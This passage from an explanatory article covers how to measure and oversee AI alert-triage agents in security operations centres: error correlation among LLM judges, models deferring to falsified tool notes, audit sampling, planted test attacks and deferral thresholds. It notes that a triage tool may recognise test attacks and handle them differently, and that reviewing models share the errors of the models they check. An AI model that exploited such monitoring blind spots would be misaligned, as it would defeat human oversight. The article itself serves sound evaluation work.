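The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system did, so most of AIDA's advantage over the earlier methods comes from a better first investigation. The Strategist is instructed to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, to try other searches when the first ones find little, and to escalate when the alert itself contains signs of an attack tool. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 separate alerts from the same four-day recording, so some of the gain may be specific to the attacks in that recording.

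Only removing the Judge made a statistically clear difference. The Adversary then made the final decision and raised more false alarms. Removing the Adversary lowered the F1 score from 0.952 to 0.946, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the Adversary contributes anything, although adding it to the Strategist and Judge more than doubles the number of tokens used.

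The result also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, AIDA's extra rounds of investigation corrected 18 wrong verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong. With GPT-OSS 120B, they corrected seven and made none wrong.

### AIDA at a realistic base rate

AIDA's precision was 94.8% on a sample in which 18% of alerts were attack-related. On the invented day, only 0.1% are. If AIDA's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 9.7 of the 10 attack alerts and escalate 1.17% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 117. Its precision would be

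$$\frac{9.7}{9.7 + 117} \approx 8\%.$$

Even so, the team would have about 127 alerts to investigate instead of 10,000. The 31 reversals matter more here than they did in the test, because without them AIDA would raise about 420 false alarms a day and its precision would be about 2%.

Assuming unchanged error rates is generous, because most attack alerts in the benchmark came from rules that raised no harmless alerts. In a second recording, which had a lower base rate of 5.9% and more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. That is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts are too few to establish a miss rate.

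### Why two models make the same mistake

The single miss in that second recording was caused by shared evidence. An attacker was guessing directory names on a web server. The Strategist searched for a web path that appeared only once in the attack, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge received the same incomplete evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. Neither can run its own search, although either can point out a gap it detects.

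A second model with its own search tools could find what the first agent overlooked, but it might run the same poor search, because developers train language models on much of the same text and refine them in similar ways. If several models have learned that a certain kind of scan is routine, they will tend to dismiss it even when they have complete logs.

Buying the second model from another vendor may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors models made when picking the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. Frontier models from different providers had about as many errors in common as three Gemini models did.

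To see what this could do to a second look, suppose two models each give a wrong verdict on 10% of alerts. If their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong on the same alert is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9.$$

If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 6% of cases, so the second model repeats about six in ten of the first one's errors.

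Adding more models helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as $n$ judges with an average error correlation $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Ten smaller judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than 0.1%.

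Combining models of different ability worked better. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07 on average. But the small models were much less accurate, and on one of the two datasets the three frontier models from different vendors still had the best majority vote. If the second model is better than the first, a SOC should consider using it for the first verdict. For mathematics questions, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* did not establish that cross-model corrections work better than using the more accurate model alone.

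None of these experiments used security alerts, and the cause of the shared errors is uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but could not separate the effect of shared training from other explanations, such as reading instructions too literally.

### Deferring to another tool's findings

A second model often sees the first one's conclusion, which may make it less likely to check for itself. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Each model received a function and notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. The falsified notes either described a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or marked an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

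False assurances significantly lowered the detection rate for vulnerable functions in five of the eleven model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances.

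If reviewing models behave the same way in triage, they will check escalations (alarms) harder than dismissals (assurances), which is the opposite of what a SOC needs. AIDA's 31 reversals fit that pattern but are weak evidence for it, because the Strategist's decisions included 43 false alarms and only seven missed attacks for the reviewer to find.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't work reliably. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify improved accuracy by 18 points on the original functions, but by only 7 points on new ones, which was not statistically significant. A separate verification step worked better. One model call checked each note against the code, and the auditing model then received the refuted claims marked as contradicted. In a test planned in advance, one model's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which could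 have been chance. A SOC could copy this design by having a separate call check each factual claim in a dismissal against the stored search results.

### Models as graders of SOC reports

A model can also grade the written reasoning without deciding the alert again. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 security practitioners and built a checklist for SOC reports, with questions such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Models and practitioners then scored 50 reports against it. The rank correlation between the models' and practitioners' scores, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.38 to 0.66 depending on the model. Grading one report cost about four cents.

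The researchers also planted defects in 44 reports, for example by removing the reasons for a conclusion. Their grader found 38 of the defects at least partly, and a simpler one found 31. The test included only defective reports, so it doesn't measure how often the grader flags sound ones.

Grading reports this way is useful for finding dismissals with poor explanations, but finding wrong dismissals is a different task. All 40 of the real reports concluded that the alert was benign, so the scores don't show whether the grader would recognise a missed attack. Models may also be poor judges of the grading. Three practitioners rated the new grader's comments slightly less accurate than the simpler grader's, while a language model rated them more accurate.

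A SOC shouldn't use a second model's verdicts as reference labels without checking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model grades others, it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. A grader that repeats six in ten of an agent's errors would mark those errors as correct, making the agent appear much more reliable than it is.

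## How many decisions must people check to know the error rate?

Experts have to supply the reference labels, and their time is expensive. If one check takes ten minutes, reading all 9,794 of Tool B's dismissals on the invented day would take more than 1,600 hours. A SOC therefore has to estimate the error rate from a sample, which is hard when almost every dismissal is correct.

### What a clean sample rules out

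Suppose reviewers pick 300 of 10,000 dismissals at random and find no missed attacks. If a share $p$ of all the dismissals is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find no error is about $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 checks find no missed attacks, the limit is 1%, so the 10,000 dismissals could still include about 100 missed attacks. The true number may well be zero, and the sample only makes a number much above 100 implausible. One missed attack in the sample raises the limit from about 100 missed attacks to about 160, and two raise it to about 210.

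Tool B missed four attacks on the invented day. To rule out five or more among 10,000 dismissals, reviewers would need to check about 4,500 and find no missed attacks. The $3/n$ formula gives 6,000 because it doesn't account for the share of the queue being sampled. A SOC can also spread the work over time. If it checks 200 dismissals a day for 30 days and finds no errors, the upper limit on the average error share is 0.05%, or five per 10,000. But a monthly average could hide a bad week or mix the results of two model versions.

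Even a tight limit on wrong dismissals doesn't give the miss rate, which also depends on how many attack alerts the tool escalated. Tool B escalated six. If the SOC knows only that 300 random dismissals were clean, Tool B could have missed anywhere from 0 to about 100 attack alerts, which would put its miss rate between 0 and about 94%.

Some vendors check a fixed share of all alerts. In *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025), Intezer says its analysts evaluate a random 5% of all alerts each week. If Tool B repeated its invented day for a week, it would miss 28 attacks. A 5% sample would contain one or two of them on average, and none in about one week in four.

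### Sampling flagged and unflagged dismissals at different rates

If software already flags suspicious dismissals, reviewers can check those more heavily. Stratified sampling means dividing the dismissals into groups, called strata, and sampling each group at its own rate. Here is an invented example with 10,000 dismissals:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals | 500 | 9,500 |
| Sampling rate | 20% | 2% |
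| Dismissals checked | 100 | 190 |
| Missed attacks found | 4 | 1 |
| Dismissals that each find represents | 5 | 50 |
| Estimated missed attacks | 20 | 50 |

To estimate the total, the auditor divides the finds in each group by that group's sampling rate:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{4}{0.2} + \frac{1}{0.02} = 70.$$

Without these weights, the auditor would extrapolate from 5 errors in 290 checks to about 170 missed attacks in the whole queue. That estimate is far too high, because flagged dismissals make up a third of the sample but only 5% of the queue.

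The estimate of 70 missed attacks is still very uncertain because 50 of them come from a single attack found among the unflagged dismissals. The estimate would be 20 if reviewers had drawn a harmless dismissal instead, and 120 if they had found one more attack in that group. A 95% confidence interval for the unflagged group alone runs from 1 to about 275 missed attacks. The standard error of the total is about 50, and 97% of the variance comes from the unflagged group.

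A simple random sample of 290 dismissals would have had a slightly smaller standard error, about 48 if the true counts match the estimates. But the stratified sample helped reviewers find more missed attacks. They found five, while a simple random sample of the same size would contain two on average. To halve the stratified sample's standard error, reviewers would have to check about 760 unflagged dismissals instead of 190. A SOC therefore has to decide how to divide its reviewers' time between finding errors and estimating how many there are. If it checks only flagged dismissals, it can't estimate the total number of errors.

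The weights are correct only if the dismissals to check were chosen at random within each group. A reviewer who skips cases that look obviously fine breaks this rule. The system should store each dismissal's sampling rate in the decision record when it draws the sample, because the rate may be impossible to reconstruct after the flagging rules change.

*AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a template, recommends reviewing small random samples of closed and escalated alerts every day and one theme, such as an alert type, every week. Only the random samples can be used to estimate the error rate for the whole queue. The template also recommends tracking how often analysts reverse the tool's dismissals. In the example above, dividing the five reversals by all 10,000 dismissals would give 0.05%, far below the weighted estimate of 0.7%.

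### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to judge large batches. Inspectors test a small random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accept or reject the whole lot based on the results. The US military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

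NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces how the military's tables became the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974. The current edition of its first part is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). A user first sets an acceptance quality limit (AQL), which is the highest average percentage of defective items that counts as satisfactory. Tables then turn the AQL and the lot size into a sample size $n$ and an acceptance number $c$, the largest number of defective items that the sample may contain. If a share $p$ of the lot is defective, the chance that it passes is about

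$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

One standard plan for a lot of 10,000, with an AQL of 0.65%, has inspectors check 200 items and accept the lot if at most three are defective. Applied to a day's dismissals, with missed attacks as the defects, it would work like this:

| Missed attacks among 10,000 dismissals | Chance that the day passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% |
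| 65 | 96% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 180 | 51% |
| 330 | 10% |

The tool in the first row, which dismisses everything on the invented day, would fail this inspection less than once in 50 years. Even if a single missed attack in the sample were enough to fail the inspection, the tool would pass 82% of the time.

The rules for changing the amount of inspection could make matters worse by allowing less inspection of a tool that catches no attacks. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the ancestor of the ISO standard, inspectors switch to tighter inspection when two of five consecutive lots fail. After ten consecutive lots pass, they may switch to lighter inspection if the samples contained few enough defects, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard also lets them skip whole lots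 from a consistently good producer.

ISO intends ISO 2859-1 for a continuing series of lots that one producer makes with one process. A vendor that replaces the model or rewrites the prompt has arguably changed the process, so a clean record from before the update shouldn't qualify the tool for lighter inspection. The SOC also has to decide what rejecting a lot means. ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026* describes rejection as economic and psychological pressure on the producer to maintain quality. A factory can return a bad lot, but a SOC would have to reopen a day's worth of dismissed alerts, after any intruder had already had a day to act.

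The military standard lets the authority require inspection of every unit for critical defects. A defect is critical if it is likely to endanger people or stop a major item, such as a ship or aircraft, from doing its job. A missed attack is more like a critical defect than a scratched casing, but a SOC buys a triage tool so that people don't have to inspect every alert.

Dropzone AI, which sells a triage agent, says it applies ISO 2859-1 and its American counterpart to the agent's investigations, treating each one like a product from a factory line. Its analysts audit samples, and the company tracks precision and recall (the share of malicious alerts that the agent escalates, or one minus the miss rate) as rolling averages over several periods. It says it prioritizes recall over precision. All of this is self-reported, and Dropzone's description gives no sample size, AQL or measured result.

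Without those figures, we can't tell how well Dropzone knows its recall. Estimating recall requires finding missed attacks among the dismissed alerts, and samples of the usual size mostly contain none. Dropzone also weights its averages so that no single category of alert, such as phishing, dominates its figures. This helps to spot a weak category, but an estimate for the whole queue has to weight each category by its actual share of the alerts, even if one category then dominates.

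Expel, a company that monitors other firms' systems, applied the standard to its human analysts before triage agents existed. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes a daily check of 20 out of about 500 alerts, with a limit of four defects. If one of the 500 were a missed attack, the sample would have a 4% chance of including it, and the day would still pass because one defect is within the limit. If the limit were applied literally, a day on which analysts mishandled a fifth of the alerts would also pass 63% of the time. However, Expel's inspectors mainly check whether analysts followed the right process, and they fix and record each defect even when the day passes.

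Such samples work well for common defects. In ALERT-BENCH, about 21% of dismissals came after searches that returned no records. A random sample of 200 dismissals would contain about 41 of these, give or take 11, which is precise enough to show whether a new prompt has improved the agent's searches. A SOC can therefore use a modest daily sample to monitor how well the agent investigates, but it needs another method to measure missed attacks.

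### Planting test attacks

Random checks are inefficient because nearly all the alerts checked are harmless. At the invented day's base rate, reviewers would have to read 50,000 alerts on average to see 50 from attacks. A SOC can instead plant 50 attacks itself. Testers imitate an attack on a real system without doing damage, or insert recorded attack logs, and count how often the tool dismisses the resulting alerts. They know which alerts they caused, so they can calculate a miss rate directly.

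If the tool dismisses 2 of 50 planted alerts, its estimated miss rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. If it dismisses none, the upper limit is about 6%. Ndichu and colleagues describe a limit of 2% as typical in production. Supporting that limit would take about 150 planted alerts with no misses. The alerts should also differ from each other, because 150 copies of one web scan test little more than whether the tool recognises that scan.

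The result applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers chose. Suppose a tool misses 2% of web scans and 40% of logins with stolen passwords. If nine in ten of the planted attacks are scans and the rest are these logins, its measured miss rate will be 5.8%. If half are scans, it will be 21%. Nobody knows the mix of attacks that a SOC will face, so it is better to report a separate rate for each kind. Even separate rates won't cover techniques that nobody has thought of, because testers can't plant them.

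A tool may also recognise a test, for example because the attack comes from a machine that only testers use or contains the name of a well-known testing program. At Elastic, a maker of security software, triage agents receive a note when an account belongs to a group with elevated risk, such as security researchers. If those researchers ran the tests from their own accounts, the note could make the agents more likely to flag a test attack than a real one made through an accountant's login.

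Test attacks can have side effects too. A tool with permission to contain attacks might disconnect a working server, so testers need to agree on limits beforehand. They should label the planted alerts in a file that the tool can't read, and later remove them from the SOC's statistics and from any history the tool learns from. Some planted attacks won't raise an alert. Testers should count these separately, because the detection rules missed them and the triage tool had nothing to decide.

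### When reviewers have seen the verdict

All these calculations assume that the reference labels are right. Elastic's published figures show how much can depend on where the labels come from. The company reports that the accuracy of its triage agents in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92% when it gave them more context without changing the model. The added context included the detection rule's investigation guide, user details from the personnel system, and the outcomes of the past 30 days of cases from the same rule.

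Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason an analyst selects when closing the case. But the agent's verdict and summary are already in the case when the analyst opens it. The team also receives them in a chat message with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closing notes and closes the case with one click. An analyst who disagrees has to investigate and explain why.

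The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Elastic says that before the change, its analysts had stopped reading the agent's summaries because they were so often wrong. Many of the closing reasons behind the 60% were therefore probably independent of the agent. After the change, analysts read the summary and often closed the case immediately. Suppose the improved agent would match an independent analyst in 80% of cases, and analysts who see its verdict accept it in 60% of the remaining cases. The measured agreement would then be $80\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 92\%$.

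Those two inputs are invented. Elastic's agents probably did improve, since they had much more to work with, but comparing verdicts with closing reasons can't separate real improvement from analysts following the agent. The agents also receive past closing reasons and are instructed to treat them as the truth. If an analyst accepts a wrong dismissal today, the agents can later use it as evidence for another.

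Overall agreement also has the same weakness as accuracy when most cases are harmless, and Elastic doesn't report a miss rate.

### Blind double review

To avoid this problem, reviewers should label each case without seeing the tool's verdict, confidence or explanation. In blind double review, two experts do this separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The SOC should mix dismissed and escalated alerts in each batch and remove any sign of which ones software flagged. A reviewer who knows that every case was dismissed can guess that nearly all are harmless.

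Most of this has been done at scale in a related task, ranking security incidents (groups of related alerts) by urgency. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) tested Microsoft software that does this. Experts reviewed the entire queue at each of 1,000 organisations and used a fixed set of criteria to choose the 20 incidents that most needed attention. They couldn't see the software's scores or any competing ranking, and because they searched the whole queue, they could pick incidents that the software had ranked low. For a separate public dataset covering 499 queues, experts also resolved disagreements before the labels were final.

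The same researchers found that users kept the software's default order in 97.4% of sessions. They treat this as a sign of adoption, not as proof that the order was right. Similarly, a SOC should not assume a dismissal was correct because nobody reopened it.

Experts will disagree, and when attacks are rare, a high rate of agreement can hide it. Suppose two reviewers label the same 300 dismissals. Each identifies six missed attacks, but only three are the same. They agree on 294 of the 300 cases, or 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

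$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these reviewers are only about halfway there. If the SOC counts only the attacks that both identified, 1% of the dismissals are wrong. If it counts every attack that either identified, the figure is 3%. For 10,000 dismissals, that is the difference between 100 missed attacks and 300, before any allowance for sampling error.

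Reviewers' mistakes matter more as real errors get rarer. If a reviewer wrongly calls 0.5% of harmless dismissals attacks, checking all of Tool B's dismissals would produce about 49 false discoveries alongside the four real ones. A second expert should therefore confirm every supposed miss, since there are few enough to recheck them all. Reviewers can also mistake attacks for harmless activity, and catching those mistakes requires rechecking some of the dismissals that the first reviewer considered harmless. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the missed attacks they read, the limit from a clean sample rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$, and 300 clean checks would allow about 125 missed attacks instead of 100.

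### Checking only what the tool escalates

Verification bias arises when the tool's verdict determines which cases get a reliable label. In a SOC, this happens when an auditor uses only the alerts that analysts investigated, since those are mostly the ones the tool escalated.

Suppose Tool B repeats its invented day for 30 days. It catches 180 attack alerts and misses 120, so its true miss rate is 40%. If the SOC checks only escalations, the apparent miss rate is 0%. If it also checks a random 2% of dismissals, it should find two or three missed attacks. With two finds, an auditor who forgets to weight them calculates

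$$\frac{2}{180 + 2} \approx 1.1\%.$$

Each find represents 50 dismissals, so the correct estimate is

$$\frac{2/0.02}{180 + 2/0.02} = \frac{100}{280} \approx 36\%.$$

This is close to the true rate, but with only two finds it could easily have been much further off. Adding missed attacks that came to light in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint, doesn't solve the problem, because those attacks tend to be the noisy ones and nobody knows what share of all missed attacks they represent.

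### Microsoft's 120-day measurement

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports an unusually detailed measurement of a security agent in live use. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent runs at tens of thousands of organisations. It investigates incidents that Microsoft's software has already prioritised, rather than triaging alerts. For each incident, it gathers related records into a timeline and tests possible explanations against them in two rounds. If it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts don't cover, it raises a new alert. The results are self-reported, and both researchers work for Microsoft.

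Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts. They judged 871 correct and 217 false, a precision of 80.1% (95% confidence interval: 77.6% to 82.3%). Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about an attacker's first entry. Freitas and Gharib explain that early signs of an attack come with little context and can look like unusual but harmless logins. Microsoft had earlier advertised a precision of "85+%" over several months and thousands of alerts.

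The confidence interval covers only chance variation among graded alerts. Customers chose which alerts to grade, and the researchers acknowledge that feedback was sparse and uneven. They checked whether a few organisations dominated the feedback and found that the ten most active supplied 23% of the grades. That check doesn't show whether customers were equally likely to grade correct and false alerts. The true precision would be about 67% if they were twice as likely to grade a correct alert, and about 89% if they were twice as likely to grade a false one. Both figures are well outside the published interval. Customers also saw the agent's explanation before grading, so their grades weren't blind.

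Microsoft could narrow this down by having experts grade a random sample of the agent's alerts. Its experts reviewed 1,764 alerts to judge whether they added anything new, and considered only 1.5% redundant or of low value. This is not a second measure of precision, because an alert can name a machine that no earlier alert mentioned and still be wrong about it.

The agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Customers had nothing to grade in the other 85%, so the live data can't show how often the agent overlooked an attack. To test that, Freitas and Gharib used a method related to planted attacks. They took 10 complex incidents, removed every alert about one phase of the attack, and checked whether the agent could recover the missing activity from the remaining raw records. With GPT-5.4, the agent recovered 66% of the missing activity on average, and 97% of what it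 reported was correct.

Hiding alerts is a sensible way to measure misses, because the researchers knew what they had hidden. But 10 incidents is a very small sample, and testing them repeatedly doesn't make them more varied. The test was also easier than finding an intruder who triggers no alerts, since each incident still had about ten visible alerts to guide the agent. The customers graded an agent that ran on the older GPT-4.1, which had an average F1 of 0.65 in the hidden-alert test, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4. The precision from live use and the 66% recovery rate therefore describe two different versions of the agent.

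Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* points out that the results come from Microsoft's own environment and data, and that almost no competitor has published comparable figures. A customer can't use Microsoft's results to choose between products, but it could repeat the hidden-alert test on its own past incidents.

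## When should a person decide instead of the system?

An attacker may have had days to work by the time reviewers find the missed attack in a sample. A SOC can prevent some of these errors with a deferral rule, under which the system hands a decision to a person before acting. The rule requires an estimate of how likely an attack is and a cost for each kind of mistake. The costs below are invented, and a SOC would have to supply its own.

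### When a dismissal is worth reviewing

The simplest kind of deferral is the reject option, in which a classifier gives no answer when it is too likely to be wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. If every error has a loss of 1 and handing a case to a person has a loss of $d$, the classifier should hand the case over whenever its chance of error exceeds $d$. A SOC has to adapt this rule because its reviewers also miss attacks.

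Suppose a tool is about to dismiss an alert. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert comes from an attack and $r$ the chance that a reviewer would catch that attack. Dismissing the alert without review has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. A review costs $C_{\text{review}}$ and leaves an expected cost of $p(1-r)\,C_{\text{miss}}$, because the reviewer may miss the attack too. The review is worth its cost if

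$$C_{\text{review}} + p(1-r)\,C_{\text{miss}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,r\,C_{\text{miss}} > C_{\text{review}}.$$

If a review costs $20, a missed attack costs $50,000 and $r$ is 0.8, the threshold is

$$p = \frac{20}{0.8 \times 50{,}000} = 0.0005,$$

or one in 2,000.

On the invented day, 10 of the 10,000 alerts come from attacks, so the average alert has a $p$ of 0.001, twice the threshold. A SOC without a triage tool would gain by having people read every alert, since the reviews would cost $200,000 and prevent $400,000 in losses. Tool B dismisses 9,794 alerts, four of them wrongly, so the average dismissed alert has a $p$ of about 0.0004, just under the threshold. At the supercomputing centre, where about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a successful attack, the average review would cost $20 and prevent $4 in losses.

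The rule leaves out reviewers' false alarms. If reviewers wrongly escalate 0.5% of harmless alerts and each escalation costs $400 to investigate, a review effectively costs $22 and the threshold rises to 0.00055.

### When only 200 reviews a day are possible

Averages hide the dismissals that most need a review. Suppose Tool B's dismissals divide like this:

| Risk | Dismissals | $p$ | Expected missed attacks | Saving per review |
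|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 1% | 2.0 | $400 |
| Medium | 1,800 | 0.1% | 1.8 | $40 |
| Low | 7,794 | 0.003% | 0.2 | $1 |

With enough staff, the SOC should review all 2,000 high-risk and medium-risk dismissals. That would cost $40,000 and prevent about three missed attacks, worth $152,000. If the team can do only 200 reviews a day, it should read the high-risk dismissals, which would cost $4,000 and save an expected $80,000.

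The limit effectively raises the price of a review, because each one takes the place of another. The rule becomes

$$p\,r\,C_{\text{miss}} > C_{\text{review}} + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the net saving from the best review that the team has to skip. Here that review would save $40 and cost $20, so $\lambda$ is $20. If $\lambda$ stays well above zero for months, the SOC would save money by adding reviewers.

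The team should rank alerts by $p\,r\,C_{\text{miss}}$, not by $p$ alone. An alert with a $p$ of 0.2% on a server where a missed attack would cost $500,000 should come before one with a $p$ of 1% on an ordinary laptop, because reviewing the server alert would save $800 on average and reviewing the laptop alert would save $400.

Reviewing 200 dismissals chosen at random would save only about $3,300, less than the reviews cost. The SOC still needs random checks to estimate its error rate, but it should add them to the 200 high-risk reviews. Replacing 50 high-risk reviews with random ones would lose about $19,000 in expected savings, while 50 additional reviews would cost $1,000.

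### Isolating a machine before anyone has looked

Containment needs a different rule because acting too early also does damage. Suppose an analyst will look at an alert in half an hour, and the system has to choose between isolating the machine now and waiting. If the machine is harmless, isolating it costs $C_{\text{outage}}$. If an attacker is on it, waiting costs $C_{\text{delay}}$. The system should act at once if

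$$p\,C_{\text{delay}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{outage}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{outage}}}{C_{\text{outage}} + C_{\text{delay}}}.$$

If the delay costs $30,000, the threshold for a laptop whose outage costs $2,000 is 2,000/32,000, or about 6%. For a server whose outage costs $200,000, it is 200,000/230,000, or about 87%. When $p$ is 50%, the system should isolate the laptop immediately but phone someone about the server.

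This assumes that during a real attack the team would have taken the machine offline anyway, so isolating it early adds no cost. If the team could have removed the attacker while the server kept running, the outage costs $200,000 whether or not the alert is right. That is more than the $30,000 acting early could save, so the system should never isolate this server on its own.

Both costs also depend on how quickly people work. If analysts respond in five minutes instead of thirty, and the damage grows evenly over time, the delay costs $5,000 and the thresholds rise to 29% and 98%. If analysts still take thirty minutes but the team restores the server quickly enough to cut the outage cost to $20,000, the server's threshold falls from 87% to 40%.

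Some detectors give only an anomaly score, not a probability. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, derive a threshold for such scores, assuming that harmless and attack scores each follow a bell curve of the same width. The threshold depends on the ratio

$$\eta = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}} \times \text{share of harmless events}}{C_{\text{miss}} \times \text{share of attacks}}.$$

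When $\eta$ is 1, the threshold lies midway between the average harmless score and the average attack score. On the invented day, this happens only if a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed attack is less bad than that, the threshold has to be higher.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Both cost rules need a good estimate of $p$, and confidence scores from language models are often badly calibrated. An error in $p$ increases the expected loss only if it changes the decision. The added loss is then the distance between the true $p$ and the threshold, multiplied by $r\,C_{\text{miss}}$ for a review or by $C_{\text{outage}} + C_{\text{delay}}$ for containment.

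| Decision | Threshold | Estimated $p$ | True $p$ | Mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review a dismissal | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.1% | Skips the review | $20 |
| Review a dismissal | 0.05% | 0.03% | 1% | Skips the review | $380 |
| Isolate the laptop | 6% | 3% | 10% | Waits | $1,200 |
| Isolate the server | 87% | 95% | 80% | Isolates too soon | $16,000 |
| Isolate the server | 87% | 95% | 50% | Isolates too soon | $85,000 |

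The review threshold of 0.05% is the hardest to apply because it is so close to zero. If an agent dismisses an alert with a confidence of 0.95, the implied $p$ is 5%, which is 100 times the threshold. Even a confidence of 0.999 would require a review. A SOC could instead estimate $p$ for groups of similar alerts from past reviews, but it would need about 6,000 checks without a single missed attack to establish that a group's $p$ is below 0.05%. Reviewing a fixed number of alerts makes this less of a problem, because the same 200 alerts still rank highest if the tool mistakenly doubles every $p$.

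For the server, the danger is overconfidence. Microsoft claims a precision of at least 99% for its automatic containment, well above 87%. But that is an average over many actions, some of which could have been much less likely to be right.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule considers how likely the tool is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. Learning to defer adds an estimate of the person's accuracy. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of such systems, gives a loss for each case that amounts to

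$$L = (1-d)\,L_{\text{machine}} + d\,L_{\text{human}},$$

where $d$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides for itself, as *AI, Meet Human* (2024) sets out. If all errors cost the same and people's time is free, the system should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of being right about some encrypted traffic, and an analyst with the same records has a 60% chance. The tool is unsure, but deferring would make things worse.

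*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes L2DHF, a version of learning to defer built for security alerts. A classifier first gives each alert a priority, such as critical, high or normal. If an analyst has already checked a matching alert, the system uses the analyst's priority instead. For the remaining alerts, a second model either accepts the classifier's priority or defers to an analyst. This model learns by reinforcement, adjusting its policy in response to feedback, in this case the analysts' corrections.

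The researchers tested L2DHF on two public datasets of network traffic. It was 13% to 16% more accurate than the baseline systems on critical alerts in one dataset and 60% to 67% more accurate in the other. It also deferred 37% fewer alerts in the first dataset. Because that figure is relative, a SOC can't use it to work out how many analysts it would need. Ndichu and colleagues rank benchmark tests below field studies as evidence of how a system performs in live use.

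The store of checked alerts saves work but can preserve mistakes. If an analyst wrongly marks an attack alert as normal, matching alerts will get the same priority without reaching an analyst. A SOC could limit this by giving each stored answer an expiry date and rechecking a few at random.

Fraud teams face a similar problem. Alves and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, present a system called DeCCaF that also accounts for the cost of errors and analysts' workloads. A classifier estimates the chance of fraud, a second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, and an optimiser assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The second model needs only one analyst's answer per past case, which is usually all that a company has.

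Assigning cases together can lead to far fewer errors than sending each one to the best person available when it arrives. Suppose two analysts each have time for one alert. Analyst A is right on 95% of phishing alerts and 90% of login alerts, while analyst B is right on 90% of phishing alerts and 60% of login alerts. If the phishing alert arrives first and goes to A, B gets the login alert and the expected number of errors is 0.45. Swapping the alerts reduces it to 0.20.

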